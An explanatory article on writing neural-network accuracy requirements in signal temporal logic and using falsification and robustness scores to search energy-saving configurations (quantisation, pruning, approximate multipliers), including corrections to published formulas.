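# Specifying and testing neural-network accuracy with signal temporal logic and falsification

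## Why accuracy is measured batch by batch

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating requirements on quantities that change over time, such as the speed of a car. Falsification is a testing method in which a program searches for behaviour that breaks a stated requirement. Engineers developed both for software-controlled machines. In *Energy-efficient DNN Inference on Approximate Accelerators Through Formal Property Exploration*, Spantidi, Zervakis and colleagues (2022) applied them to the accuracy of neural networks running on hardware that saves energy by computing slightly wrong answers. They objected to the usual measure, average accuracy over a whole test set, because it can barely change while a network gets much worse on some of the data.

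A neural network does arithmetic in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs (the activations) by stored numbers (the weights), adds up the products and passes the sums on. Training sets the weights, and inference applies the trained network to new data. A single inference can take billions of multiplications and additions, which is why energy use matters so much on a phone or a camera. The networks in this line of work mostly classify images, assigning each picture one label from a fixed list. Accuracy is the percentage of pictures labeled correctly. The hardware processes pictures in groups, called batches.

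### Ways to make a network cheaper

Quantisation stores each number with fewer binary digits, typically 8 bits instead of the trained network's 32. In the scheme that Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017) describe in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, a whole number q represents the real number r = S(q − Z), where S is the step size and Z is the whole number that represents zero. Eight bits allow 256 values of q. With S = 0.02 and Z = 128, a weight of 0.537 is stored as q = 155, which converts back to 0.54, an error of 0.003. Das, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Models for Small Devices*, report that a language model with 7 billion weights takes up 28 gigabytes in 32-bit form and 7 gigabytes in 8-bit form. A designer can also use fewer than 8 bits, and can set the bit width separately for each layer's weights and activations.

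Pruning sets some weights to zero or cuts whole channels out of a layer. A zero weight adds nothing to a neuron's weighted sum, so suitable hardware can skip the multiplication. Pruning usually targets the weights closest to zero, since removing them should change the sums least. The pruning ratio is the fraction removed.

An approximate multiplier is a change to the circuit itself. Binary multiplication works like long multiplication on paper, where the circuit writes one row (a partial product) for each digit of one factor and then adds the rows. *Positive/Negative Approximate Multipliers for DNN Accelerators* (Spantidi, Zervakis and colleagues, 2021) describes a multiplier that can leave out the rows for the lowest z digits. For a weight W and an activation A, it then returns W × (A − A mod 2^z), where A mod 2^z is the remainder after dividing A by 2^z. If W = 100, A = 205 and z = 3, the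 remainder is 5, so the circuit returns 100 × 200 = 20,000 instead of 20,500. Leaving out one, two or three rows saves 8.3%, 20.23% or 36.6% of the multiplier's energy. A second mode errs the other way by adding the low rows as if their digits were all 1, which in the example turns 205 into 207 and the product into 20,700. Mixing the two modes lets some of the errors cancel when the layer adds up its products.

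The 2022 paper uses a multiplier with three modes. M0 is exact, M1 makes small errors for a small saving, and M2 makes larger errors for a larger saving. A single layer can use all three. For example, a designer might send half of its multiplications to M1, a fifth to M2 and the remaining 30% to M0. Such circuits are still in development. *A Reconfigurable Multiplier Architecture for Error-Resilient Applications in RISC-V Core* (Jaswal, Krishna and Srinivasu, 2026) presents one with an exact mode and 255 levels of approximation, which software can switch between while the processor runs.

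A full set of such choices, covering every layer at once, is a configuration.

### From accuracy to an accuracy signal

The baseline for measuring a configuration's accuracy loss is the 8-bit version of the same network, unpruned and with exact multiplication. The measurement therefore excludes any accuracy the network lost in going from 32 bits to 8.

The accuracy drop on a batch is the baseline's accuracy minus the altered network's accuracy on the same images, in percentage points. Negative drops are also common, because an arithmetic error sometimes changes a wrong label to the right one. The table gives invented figures for six batches of 100 images.

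| Batch | Baseline: images right | Altered network: images right | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 70 | 1 |
| 2 | 68 | 69 | −1 |
| 3 | 74 | 74 | 0 |
| 4 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| 5 | 66 | 68 | −2 |
| 6 | 72 | 74 | −2 |

Over all 600 images, the baseline gets 421 right and the altered network 415, so the average drop is exactly 1 percentage point. The last column gives the accuracy signal (1, −1, 0, 10, −2, −2). A network that got one fewer image right than the baseline in every batch would have the signal (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) but the same average drop, so the two networks can't be told apart by the average alone.

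Temporal logic works on a sequence of values, such as a car's speed over time. Measuring accuracy batch by batch produces such a sequence, with the batch number in place of time. The values come from labelled test data, because computing accuracy requires the correct labels.

### Two networks that lost one point

Spantidi and colleagues motivated their 2022 method with two measurements on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes. They split its 10,000 test images into 100 batches of 100, so each image accounts for one percentage point of its batch's accuracy.

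The first network was ResNet44, an image classifier, altered by a method called ALWANN (Mrazek, Vasicek and colleagues, 2019). The method gives each layer one fixed approximate multiplier from a library, adjusts the weights to suit it, and uses a genetic algorithm to balance energy use against overall accuracy. It needs no retraining, which helps when the training data are private or retraining would take months. ResNet44's accuracy fell by 1 point overall, but by 10 points on batch 40. Of the batches that did worse than the baseline, more than a fifth lost over 5 points.

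The second was ResNet56 under the positive/negative multiplier, so the group was criticising its own work from the year before. The overall drop was again 1 point, and no more than a fifth of the losing batches lost over 5 points, but batch 47 lost 16. A 1-point drop over 10,000 images is a net loss of 100 correct labels, and 16 of those came from that one batch. Limiting how many batches lose more than 5 points therefore doesn't limit how much a single batch can lose, and a designer who cares about both has to specify both limits.

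Both methods had worked as designed. Each aims for low energy at an acceptable average drop in accuracy, so a configuration is not penalized for one terrible batch if the other 99 make up for it.

Compression produces the same pattern. *Automated Energy-Efficient DNN Compression under Fine-Grain Accuracy Constraints* (Spantidi and Anagnostopoulos, 2023) examines a compressed ResNet-18 on 100 random batches of 16 images from ImageNet, a much harder collection with 1,000 classes. The average drop in accuracy was 2 points, more than 40% of the batches fell below the baseline, and one batch lost more than 30 points. With 16 images in a batch, each is worth 6.25 points, so a loss of just over 30 means only five more wrong labels, and chance alone will produce some swings of that kind. The paper's plots show losses as negative numbers because it subtracts the other way round.

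Spantidi and colleagues justify measuring accuracy per batch, rather than per image or over the whole test set, with the example of a self-driving car. The car receives a steady stream of sensor data and needs acceptable accuracy on each stretch of it, because good accuracy an hour later doesn't make up for poor accuracy now. This argument is persuasive when a batch is a stretch of time. It is weaker for the CIFAR-100 measurements, because the hundred images in a batch have nothing in common except their place in the file. Shuffling the test set would change the batch-by-batch signal but not the average accuracy.

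Many studies that divide the data in other ways also support the wider claim that averages hide damage. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) sorted results by class in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* Removing half of an ImageNet classifier's weights lowered its accuracy only from 76.68% to 75.87%, averaged over 30 trainings, yet the accuracy of 170 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than that of the network as a whole. With one form of 8-bit quantisation, overall accuracy was 76.46% and 119 classes did so.

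*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compares compressed language models with their originals item by item. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different items right. Average accuracy can therefore hide changes on individual items. The accuracy signal can too, on a smaller scale, because a batch's accuracy is also an average. For example, batch 3 in the table above has a drop of 0, but five images could be newly wrong and five newly right.

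A batch-by-batch check would miss some failures. Das and colleagues found a compressed language model that scored 71% on a test of yes/no questions while giving the same answer to 97 questions out of 100. When they weighted the two answers equally, its accuracy was 52.6%, barely better than chance. If every batch holds a similar mix of yes and no questions, such a model scores about the same on all of them. Checking by batch detects losses concentrated in particular stretches of the data, so losses concentrated in one class need a separate check.

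### Too many configurations to try

Suppose a designer has decided which signals are acceptable and wants the configuration that saves the most energy within those limits. There are too many configurations to test them all. Spantidi and Anagnostopoulos count them for bit widths alone. Each layer has 8 possible widths for its weights and 8 for its activations, which makes 8 × 8 = 64 choices per layer and 8^(2L) configurations for a network of L layers. Three layers give 262,144 configurations. Twenty layers give 8^40, or about 1.3 × 10^36, which would take about 4 × 10^22 years to test at a million per second. Pruning adds another choice for each layer, a ratio anywhere between 0 and 0.9.

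Approximate hardware also has a very large number of possible configurations. Mrazek and colleagues consider a 50-layer network, a library of 20 multipliers and a chip with four blocks, each of which holds one type of multiplier. There are 20^4 ways to equip the blocks and 4^50 ways to assign layers to them, which gives more than 2 × 10^35 combinations. The designer cannot safely choose the multiplier for one layer at a time, because the errors of each layer feed into the next.

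People who test cars and aircraft have long had the same difficulty. *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos, 2015) gives the example of a simulated automatic transmission. The requirement is that the vehicle always stays under 120 km/h or the engine always stays below 4500 revolutions per minute. The only input is the throttle over 30 seconds, described by six settings between 0 and 100. Nobody can try every throttle schedule, so a program picks one, simulates the drive and computes a robustness value from the record. The value is positive if the drive met the requirement and negative if it did not, and its size shows by how much. The program uses this value to pick the next schedule, because a low positive value suggests that a violation may be near, which a pass or fail result alone would not show.

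For a neural network, the configuration replaces the throttle schedule and the accuracy signal replaces the speed record. The loop starts from a random configuration. The program runs the altered network on the test batches, records the accuracy signal and the energy used, and scores the signal against the requirement. An optimiser, a procedure that searches for low or high values of a function, uses the score to propose new settings for every layer, and the program runs the network again.

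A transmission engineer runs the search to find a failure, whereas a network designer expects failures, since a sufficiently crude network will break any accuracy requirement. The designer wants configurations that come close to breaking the requirement without doing so, because energy savings tend to be largest there. In the compression experiments, Spantidi and Anagnostopoulos stop after 100 rounds, which for a network the size of ResNet-18 means trying 100 of at least 10^30 possible configurations. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how well the score guides the search, and the score depends on exactly how the designer has written the requirement.

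## Writing accuracy requirements as temporal-logic formulas

A requirement such as "accuracy should rarely drop much" is too vague for a program to check. Writing it as a signal temporal logic (STL) formula makes it precise, because the formula is either true or false for any recorded signal. Maler and Ničković introduced STL in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (2004). Their later overview, *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, describes how they used it to check simulated voltages in a flash-memory design and a memory interface.

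### The language

The simplest formula is a predicate, which compares a measured quantity with a constant. If d is the accuracy drop, the predicate d ≤ 5 is true on every batch where accuracy dropped by at most 5 points. "Not" and "and" work as in ordinary logic, and "or" and "if … then" are defined from them. An if-then formula is false only on a batch where the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false.

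The temporal operators describe a batch and the batches after it. For any formulas φ and ψ, "always φ" is true on a batch if φ is true on that batch and every later one. "Eventually φ" is true if φ is true on that batch or at least one later one. "φ until ψ" is true if ψ is true on the current batch or a later one, and φ is true on every batch from the current one up to that point. An interval in braces limits which batches count, so "eventually{1–3} φ" means that φ is true on at least one of the next three batches. A signal satisfies a formula if the formula is true on the first batch.

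"Until" is the only temporal operator the language strictly needs. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a version for sampled signals in which "eventually φ" abbreviates "true until φ", and "always φ" abbreviates "not eventually not φ". The table applies the operators to the six-batch signal (1, −1, 0, 10, −2, −2).

| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
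| Accuracy drop d | 1 | −1 | 0 | 10 | −2 | −2 |
| d ≤ 5 | true | true | true | false | true | true |
| always (d ≤ 5) | false | false | false | false | true | true |
| eventually (d > 5) | true | true | true | true | false | false |
| (d ≤ 0) until (d > 5) | false | true | true | true | false | false |

The last row is false on batch 1 because that batch already has a drop above 0. It is false on batches 5 and 6 because no drop above 5 occurs before the signal ends. Maler and Ničković chose to count this case as false for finite signals, which matters for requirements with deadlines.

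### A soft limit, a hard limit and an average

The obvious requirement, always (d ≤ 5), is strict for a network that has to save energy, since a single batch at 6 points violates it. Spantidi and colleagues therefore added an operator called relaxed always. The formula X%-always φ is true if φ holds on at least X% of the batches. On the six-batch signal, 80%-always (d ≤ 5) is true, because 80% of six is 4.8 and five batches are within the limit.

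Silvetti, Nenzi and colleagues (2018) had already defined an operator for the percentage of time a condition holds in *Signal Convolution Logic*. In their example, a diabetic patient's blood glucose should stay at or above 70 for at least 95% of the day, because a brief measurement error would violate a 100% requirement.

Since a soft limit doesn't restrict the remaining batches, Spantidi and colleagues add a hard limit on every batch, and they keep the usual limit on the average as well. With typical values, the full accuracy requirement is:

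80%-always (d ≤ 5) and always (d ≤ 15) and (average d ≤ 1)

The published formulas also contain an unknown energy saving, which does not change the meaning of these clauses.

The average clause depends on all the batches, but a predicate applies to the values at one batch. An STL signal can carry several quantities, so the overall average can be included as a second quantity with the same value at every batch. Spantidi and colleagues put "always" in front of the clause, which doesn't change its meaning because the average is constant.

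The limits overlap. If 100 batches of 100 images have an average drop of 1 point, the drops add up to 100 points. If no batch improves on the baseline, each batch that drops more than 5 points accounts for at least 6 of those 100, so at most 16 batches can drop that far and the 80% clause can't fail. The clause starts to matter when gains on some batches offset losses on others. If 30 batches lose 8 points each and 70 gain 2 each, the total drop is 240 − 140 = 100 points, so the average is still 1, and no batch comes near a 15-point drop. But only 70% of the batches are within 5 points, so the network fails the soft limit.

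The wording and the formulas also differ in borderline cases. The 2022 paper's English requirement is that the average drop be "below" the threshold, but its formula uses ≤. The six-batch signal has an average of exactly 1, so with a threshold of 1 it satisfies the formula but not the English requirement. The paper's list of queries likewise pairs "less than 5%" with a formula that uses ≤ 5. For batches of 100 images, these two limits differ by one image per batch.

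### Eighty percent of which batches?

A larger mismatch concerns which batches the percentage is taken over. Spantidi and colleagues motivate the soft limit by requiring that, of the batches that do worse than the baseline, no more than 20% lose over 5 points, and they explain the formula the same way. But the relaxed always operator counts every batch, including those that improved, and the descriptions in their list of queries also refer simply to a share of "the batches".

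Suppose 50 of 100 batches lose accuracy, and 15 of those lose more than 5 points. If at least 80% of batches must lose no more than 5 points, the network passes when we count all batches (85 of 100) but fails when we count only the batches that lose accuracy (35 of 50, or 70%).

The formula is never stricter than the requirement as worded. If at most a fifth of the batches that lose accuracy lose more than 5 points, then at most a fifth of all batches do, since the losing batches are only some of them. But a network can satisfy the formula and still break the requirement as worded. More than a fifth of the losing batches of ResNet44, the paper's motivating example, lost over 5 points, which breaks the requirement as worded. It breaks the formula only if more than 20 of all 100 batches lost that much. For example, if 60 batches lost accuracy and 14 of them lost over 5 points, ResNet44 would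 satisfy the formula.

To apply the 80% requirement only to batches that lost accuracy, the formula has to leave the other batches out of the count. An if-then doesn't do this. The formula 80%-always (if d > 0 then d ≤ 5) is true on exactly the same signals as 80%-always (d ≤ 5), because a batch with d ≤ 0 makes the if-then true automatically and still counts towards the 80%. *A Probabilistic Temporal Logic with Frequency Operators and Its Model Checking* (Tomita, Hagihara and Yonezaki, 2011) defines an operator that does leave them out. It takes the time points that meet one condition and limits the share of them that also meet another. Here it requires d ≤ 5 on at least 80% of the batches with d > 0. If no batch lost accuracy, the share is zero divided by zero. The paper counts that case as true, which is right for a network that never did worse than the baseline.

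However, the worded version has its own flaw, because a failing network can pass by getting worse. In the earlier example, 15 of 50 losing batches were over the limit. If the network gets slightly worse, so that 25 more batches lose 1 point each, then 15 of 75 losing batches are over the limit, which is exactly 20%, and the network passes. With relaxed always, lowering accuracy on a batch can never turn a fail into a pass. The printed formula is therefore safer for a program that searches for configurations that use fewer resources, even though it is more lenient than the text around it. A designer who wants more strictness can raise X or lower the 5.

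### Counting extra errors

The compression paper by Spantidi and Anagnostopoulos states the hard limit as a number of images. Imax is the largest number of errors that a compressed network may add to the baseline's errors in one batch. Writing A_c and A_b for the compressed and baseline accuracy on a batch, as fractions between 0 and 1, the printed clause is:

always (A_c − A_b ≤ Imax / batch size)

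The inequality points the wrong way. A lossy network makes A_c − A_b negative, and a negative number is always below a positive limit, so a network that got every image wrong would satisfy the clause. What the clause actually forbids is a large improvement. The corrected version is:

always (A_c − A_b ≥ −Imax / batch size)

In terms of the accuracy drop d, the corrected clause is always (d ≤ 100 × Imax / batch size). On its worst batch, the compressed ResNet-18 that motivated the paper got five more of the 16 images wrong, so A_c − A_b was about −0.31. With Imax = 4, the limit is 0.25. The printed clause accepts this batch because −0.31 ≤ 0.25, but the corrected clause rejects it because −0.31 is below −0.25. The paper explains that the clause should rule out big drops on single batches, so the error may be only in the printed formula.

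The paper's description of Imax is also inconsistent. For one query, it allows at most 25% of the images in a batch to be misclassified and derives Imax = 4 from that, as if the limit covered all errors and not just the added ones. Its worked example fits both readings, since a baseline with 2 errors and a compressed network with 3 would pass either way with Imax = 5. But a limit on all errors would make little sense on ImageNet. Even the uncompressed classifier that Hooker and colleagues studied, at just under 77% accuracy, misclassifies almost 4 images in 16 on average, so many batches would exceed a limit of 4 without any compression.

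The paper's soft limit is a relaxed always operator with a threshold of zero, written as X%-always (A_c − A_b ≥ 0) or X%-always (d ≤ 0). The inequality is in the correct direction, but the sentence introducing it reverses the percentage. It limits misclassifications to X% of the time, so X = 70 would allow them on 70 batches in 100. The formula and the example that follows both allow them on only 30. "Misclassifications" here also has to mean a net loss of accuracy.

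After these corrections, the two papers' requirements differ only in their numbers. Both papers try average limits of 0.5, 1 and 2 points with every row of the table.

| Queries | Soft limit (points) | Share of batches within it | Hard limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, Q1 to Q3 | 3 | 40%, 60%, 80% | 15 |
| 2022, Q4 to Q6 | 5 | 40%, 60%, 80% | 15 |
| 2022, Q7 | none | none | none |
| 2023, E2 (Imax = 5) | 0 | 60% | 31.25 |
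| 2023, E1 (Imax = 4) | 0 | 70% | 25 |
| 2023, E3 (Imax = 3) | 0 | 80% | 18.75 |

The 2023 hard limits look loose mainly because the batches hold only 16 images. Spantidi and Anagnostopoulos advise dropping Imax for batches of one image, where the network can add at most one error.

### Shuffling the batches changes nothing

For a language about time, these requirements make strangely little use of it. The clause always (d ≤ 15) is true exactly when the largest drop is at most 15. The clause 80%-always (d ≤ 5), on 100 batches, is true exactly when the 80th smallest drop is at most 5. The average is the sum of the drops divided by their number. If someone shuffles the batches, the largest drop, the 80th smallest and the sum all stay the same, and joining the clauses with "and" doesn't bring order back in. The verdict therefore depends on which drops occurred and never on when. (Moving individual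 images between batches does change the drops.)

A designer could check every requirement in the table with three spreadsheet cells. STL is useful here mostly because falsification software already accepts STL formulas and turns them into the numerical scores that guide a search. Spantidi and colleagues connected one such toolbox, S-TaLiRo, to the machine-learning library TensorFlow without having to write a new optimiser.

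The "always" in front of the average would make the order of batches matter if "average" meant the running average up to the current batch, because every running average would then have to stay within the limit. The running averages of the six-batch signal are 1, 0, 0, 2.5, 1.6 and 1, so it would fail a limit of 1 at batch 4. With the same drops in the order (−2, −2, −1, 0, 1, 10), the running average never exceeds 1 and the signal passes. Spantidi and Anagnostopoulos plot a running average while a user switches between configurations, but their queries use the overall average.

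The other mistake is a missing bracket in the longest 2023 formula. If the bracket closes before the relaxed always, the formula has its intended meaning. If it closes at the very end, the relaxed always falls inside an "always", so for every batch, at least X% of the batches from that one onward must be free of net loss. The final batch would then have to be free of net loss.

### A requirement that does need time

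Suppose a drop of more than 10 points is tolerable if the network recovers quickly:

always (if d > 10 then eventually{1–3} (d ≤ 2))

After any batch that loses more than 10 points, at least one of the next three must lose no more than 2. This form is standard. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), a paper on software that checks STL formulas on robots and vehicles, uses it to require that a grant follow every request within five time steps.

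The signal (12, 4, 1, 0, 12, 3, 0, 0) satisfies the recovery requirement because the drop is at most 2 two batches after each drop of 12. The signal (0, 0, 1, 0, 12, 12, 4, 3) contains the same eight numbers but fails, because the three batches after the first 12 have drops of 12, 4 and 3. Every combination of the earlier clauses gives the same result for both signals.

One good batch may be a lucky one, so a designer might ask for a lasting recovery. Maler and Ničković give a model for this from circuit design: after a trigger, a voltage must fall below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. The equivalent for accuracy is:

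always (if d > 10 then eventually{1–3} always{0–4} (d ≤ 2))

The drop must now reach 2 or less within three batches and stay there for five in a row. The signal that passed the simpler test fails this one because its second drop of 12 interrupts the first recovery.

If accuracy drops sharply in the last batch, the requirement fails, because "eventually" must come true before the signal ends and there is no later batch in which to recover. With 100 batches, replacing the outer "always" with always{0–96} fixes this for the simpler requirement, since it then covers only batches 1 to 97, each of which has three successors. A monitor running alongside a live system has a related problem, because it can't evaluate a batch until three more have arrived. Yamaguchi and colleagues rewrite the formula so that it refers only to the past, and deliver the verdict late, here by three batches.

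The value of such a requirement depends on where the order of the batches comes from. In CIFAR-100, neighbouring batches are unrelated. If each batch independently has a 70% chance of a drop of 2 or less, the probability that three in a row all exceed that limit is 0.3³, or 2.7%, regardless of earlier batches. The formula would then indirectly measure how common good batches are.

Consecutive batches from a car's camera share a road, a time of day and the weather. A tunnel could cause a run of batches with low accuracy, and the length of that run matters to the people in the car. The order of batches also matters if the system can respond to a drop in accuracy. Spantidi and Anagnostopoulos store three configurations, for high performance, standard use and power saving, and let the user switch between them at run time. In their demonstration the switches follow a timetable, but a system could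 switch to high performance after a bad batch, and a recovery deadline would state how quickly the switch must restore accuracy. A moving car has no correct labels for measuring drops in accuracy, but a test could use a recorded drive that people have labelled, played back in its original order.

### Counting inside a window

The relaxed always operator covers the whole signal at once, so an 80% requirement on 100 batches allows 20 bad batches in a row. Chen and colleagues extended STL to cumulative-time STL (CT-STL), which can prevent this with an operator that counts how often a formula is true within a stated window and compares the count with a threshold. In the notation used here, count{0–9} (d ≤ 5) ≥ 8 means that at least eight of the ten batches starting with the current one lose no more than 5 points.

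Relaxed always is the special case of count where the window is the entire signal. On 100 batches, 80%-always (d ≤ 5) is the same requirement as count{0–99} (d ≤ 5) ≥ 80. Antonelli, Buda and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *A Linear Temporal Logic of Frequencies on Finite Series of Events* that, for a fixed window, setting the threshold as a proportion of the window's length turns the count into a percentage. An upper limit needs no extra operator, because "at most 20 batches over 5 points" is the same as "at least 80 batches not over 5 points".

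The two operators part ways when the window slides. Chen and colleagues take an example from an electrical standard, under which the voltage may exceed 1.7 times its nominal peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in any one-minute window. The counterpart for a network is:

always{0–90} (count{0–9} (d ≤ 5) ≥ 8)

Every run of ten consecutive batches must now contain at least eight good ones. A signal of 100 batches passes if every fifth batch is bad, because each run of ten then contains exactly two bad batches, but it fails if the 20 bad batches are consecutive. Any 100-batch signal that passes also satisfies the plain 80% requirement, because it divides into ten separate runs with at least eight good batches each. For a car or a camera, a limit on bad batches in every run is probably closer to what a designer wants than a percentage over the whole recording.

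Ordinary STL can express such counts over a sequence of batches, although Chen and colleagues claim that it cannot. Silvetti and colleagues make a similar claim about percentages in continuous time. The formula always (if d > 5 then always{1–∞} (d ≤ 5)) means that every batch after a bad one is good, so at most one batch is bad. Wrapping it in another layer of the same form allows two bad batches, and twenty layers allow twenty, which on 100 batches is the 80% requirement. Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet (2010) had already proved the general result in *Counting LTL* for linear temporal logic, the older language of true/false sequences that STL extends. Any requirement with fixed counts can be translated into that logic without a counting operator, but the translation can be far longer, and some counts up to k need operators nested at least k − 1 deep. The counting operator is useful because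 it keeps the formula short enough for a person to read and check.

Ordinary temporal logic cannot express percentages in general when the number of batches isn't fixed in advance. The paper *"Most of" leads to undecidability* (2020) studies an operator that is true when a condition held on at least half of the past positions. That operator can describe correctly balanced brackets in a text of any length, which ordinary temporal logic cannot. According to Antonelli and colleagues, when operators of this kind are combined with "eventually", no program can decide, for every formula, whether any signal could satisfy it. This doesn't prevent testing a recorded signal, because the program only has to count.

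Counting can end a test early. Antonelli and colleagues designed their logic to determine, from the first part of a series, whether the whole series can still meet a target. If 80% of 100 batches must stay within the limit, the requirement fails at the 21st batch over it, and a program that needs only a pass or fail result can skip the rest.

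## Measuring how far a network is from breaking a requirement

A search over network settings relies on the robustness value, the signed score from the transmission example. For a network, its sign shows whether the accuracy signal satisfies the formula, and its size measures how far the signal is from the boundary between passing and failing. (It has nothing to do with a network's resistance to images that someone has altered to fool it.)

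### Computing the value

The value of a predicate is its margin, which is the limit minus the measured drop in accuracy. With a limit of 5 points, a drop of 3 has a margin of 2 and a drop of 9 has a margin of −4. Each operator combines the values of its parts.

| Formula | Robustness value on a batch |
|---|---|
| d ≤ c | c − d |
| d > c | d − c |
| not φ | the value of φ with its sign reversed |
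| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two values |
| always φ | the smallest value of φ on this batch and all later ones |
| eventually φ | the largest value of φ on this batch and all later ones |

In *GradSTL*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) explain that a minimum represents "all of these" and a maximum represents "at least one of these". If-then statements don't require a separate rule, because "if φ then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ". The value for a whole signal is the value on its first batch.

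For the six-batch signal (1, −1, 0, 10, −2, −2), the margins to a limit of 5 are 4, 6, 5, −5, 7 and 7. So always (d ≤ 5) scores −5, the smallest margin, and its negation, eventually (d > 5), scores 5.

For "φ until ψ", the program looks at each batch where ψ might come true and takes the smaller of ψ's value there and φ's lowest value before it. It then keeps the largest result. Starting from batch 2, the largest result for (d ≤ 0) until (d > 5) comes from batch 4, where d > 5 has a value of 5. But d ≤ 0 has values of 1 and 0 on batches 2 and 3, so the result is 0, even though the formula is true at batch 2.

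### What the sign and the size guarantee

A positive value guarantees that the signal satisfies the formula, and a negative value guarantees that it doesn't. This property is called soundness. A value of 0 is inconclusive. As Chevallier and colleagues note, negating a formula reverses the sign of its value, so if a formula's value is 0, its negation's value is also 0.

Scores of 0 are common for accuracy requirements because accuracy can change only by a whole number of images. If the worst drop is exactly 15, always (d ≤ 15) is true and always (d < 15) is false, but both score 0. *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2022) counts 0 as a violation, which would reject a network that just meets its limit. Checking the formula directly is safer when the score is 0.

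The size of the value also provides a guarantee, which Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011) set out in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*. If the value is 3, the verdict stays the same as long as each batch changes by less than 3 points, even if every batch changes at once. Abbas and colleagues call the set of signals within that range a robustness tube. The guarantee also covers the average clause, because the average can't change by more than the batch that changes most.

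The true distance to the boundary may be larger than the value. Lidén Eddeland, Claessen and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, point out that two logically equivalent versions of a conditional requirement can score differently. Suppose the limit is 5 points on batches where the baseline gets more than 70% right, and 10 points on the others. Writing b for the baseline's accuracy, the requirement has two equivalent forms:

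(b > 70 and d ≤ 5) or (b ≤ 70 and d ≤ 10)

(if b > 70 then d ≤ 5) and (if b ≤ 70 then d ≤ 10)

On a batch with b = 71 and d = 0, the "or" version scores 1 and the "and" version scores 5, which is the true distance. The "or" version scores low because b is 1 point from its threshold, even though crossing that threshold would only loosen the limit.

The distance is also measured in accuracy, not in how much the settings can change. A network with a value of 5 might fail after a small change to one sensitive layer or survive a large change to another. Each value describes one recorded signal. When the same configuration gives different signals on different runs, Expected Robustness Guided Monte Carlo uses the average value.

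### A score for "at least 80% of batches"

Spantidi and colleagues define when relaxed always is true but give no rule for its robustness value. We can derive one from the ordinary rules for "and" and "or". With ten batches, "at least 80% are within the limit" means that every batch in some group of eight is within the limit. The "and" rule gives each of the 45 possible groups its smallest margin as a value, and the "or" rule takes the largest of these values. That value comes from the eight batches with the largest margins, so it is the eighth-largest margin.

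In general, the value of X%-always φ is the k-th largest value of φ, where k is X% of the number of batches, rounded up. With 100 batches and X = 80, there are more than 10^20 groups of 80 batches, but the program only has to sort 100 numbers. Setting k to the number of batches gives ordinary "always", and k = 1 gives "eventually". For the six-batch signal, 80% rounds up to five batches, and the fifth largest margin is 4. Ordinary "always" gives −5 because of the single bad batch.

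Because this score comes from the standard rules, it keeps both guarantees. Silvetti and colleagues derived the same score differently when they defined their percentage-of-time operator, and they proved the score sound. They interpret it as the furthest the whole signal can shift before the verdict changes. In their counting extension of STL, Chen and colleagues also score "at least k time steps" by the k-th largest margin.

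### A worked example

Suppose a network must meet this requirement over ten batches of 100 images:

80%-always (d ≤ 5) and always (d ≤ 15) and (average d ≤ 2)

| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop d | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Margin to 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| Margin to 15 | 14 | 15 | 13 | 16 | 11 | 12 | 8 | 15 | 13 | 9 |

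In descending order, the margins to 5 are 6, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1, −1 and −2. The eighth is 1, so the soft limit scores 1. The smallest margin to 15 is 8, so the hard limit scores 8. The drops add up to 24, so the average is 2.4, and the clause that limits the average to 2 scores 2 − 2.4 = −0.4. The three clauses are joined by "and", so the whole requirement scores −0.4, the smallest of the three scores.

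The network fails, but only just. Four more correct labels among the 1,000 images would bring the average down to exactly 2.

In a search reported by Spantidi and colleagues, the robustness value went from negative to positive. They were searching for settings of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100, with the same soft and hard limits and an average limit of 1 point. By the fifth trial, 84% of the weights used the multiplier's crudest mode, and all three clauses failed. At trial 20, that share had fallen to 21% and two clauses held, but the robustness value was still negative. At the last trial, the 50th, all three clauses held and the value was positive.

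### What the value leaves out

The minimum depends only on the worst clause. In the worked example, suppose batch 7 loses 14 points instead of 7, while batch 4 gains 8 instead of 1. The average stays at 2.4 and the soft limit still scores 1. The hard limit's score falls from 8 to 1, but the total remains −0.4. An optimiser would rate the two networks equally, although two more errors on batch 7 would make the altered network break the hard limit.

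The value can also stay flat while most of the signal changes. Without the average clause, the example would score 1, and batch 5 alone would set that score. Batches 7 and 10 could both worsen to drops of 14 without lowering it, and the other seven batches could all improve without raising it. An "always" clause with a limit of 15 also scores −5 whether one batch has a 20-point drop or a hundred do. In such cases, a search may make progress on many batches without changing the score.

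Li and colleagues note that a minimum or maximum has zero slope with respect to every input except the extreme one. According to *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), the nested minimums and maximums make the value non-smooth and generally non-convex, so it can have several separate low points. Falsification programs therefore mostly use optimisers that don't need slopes.

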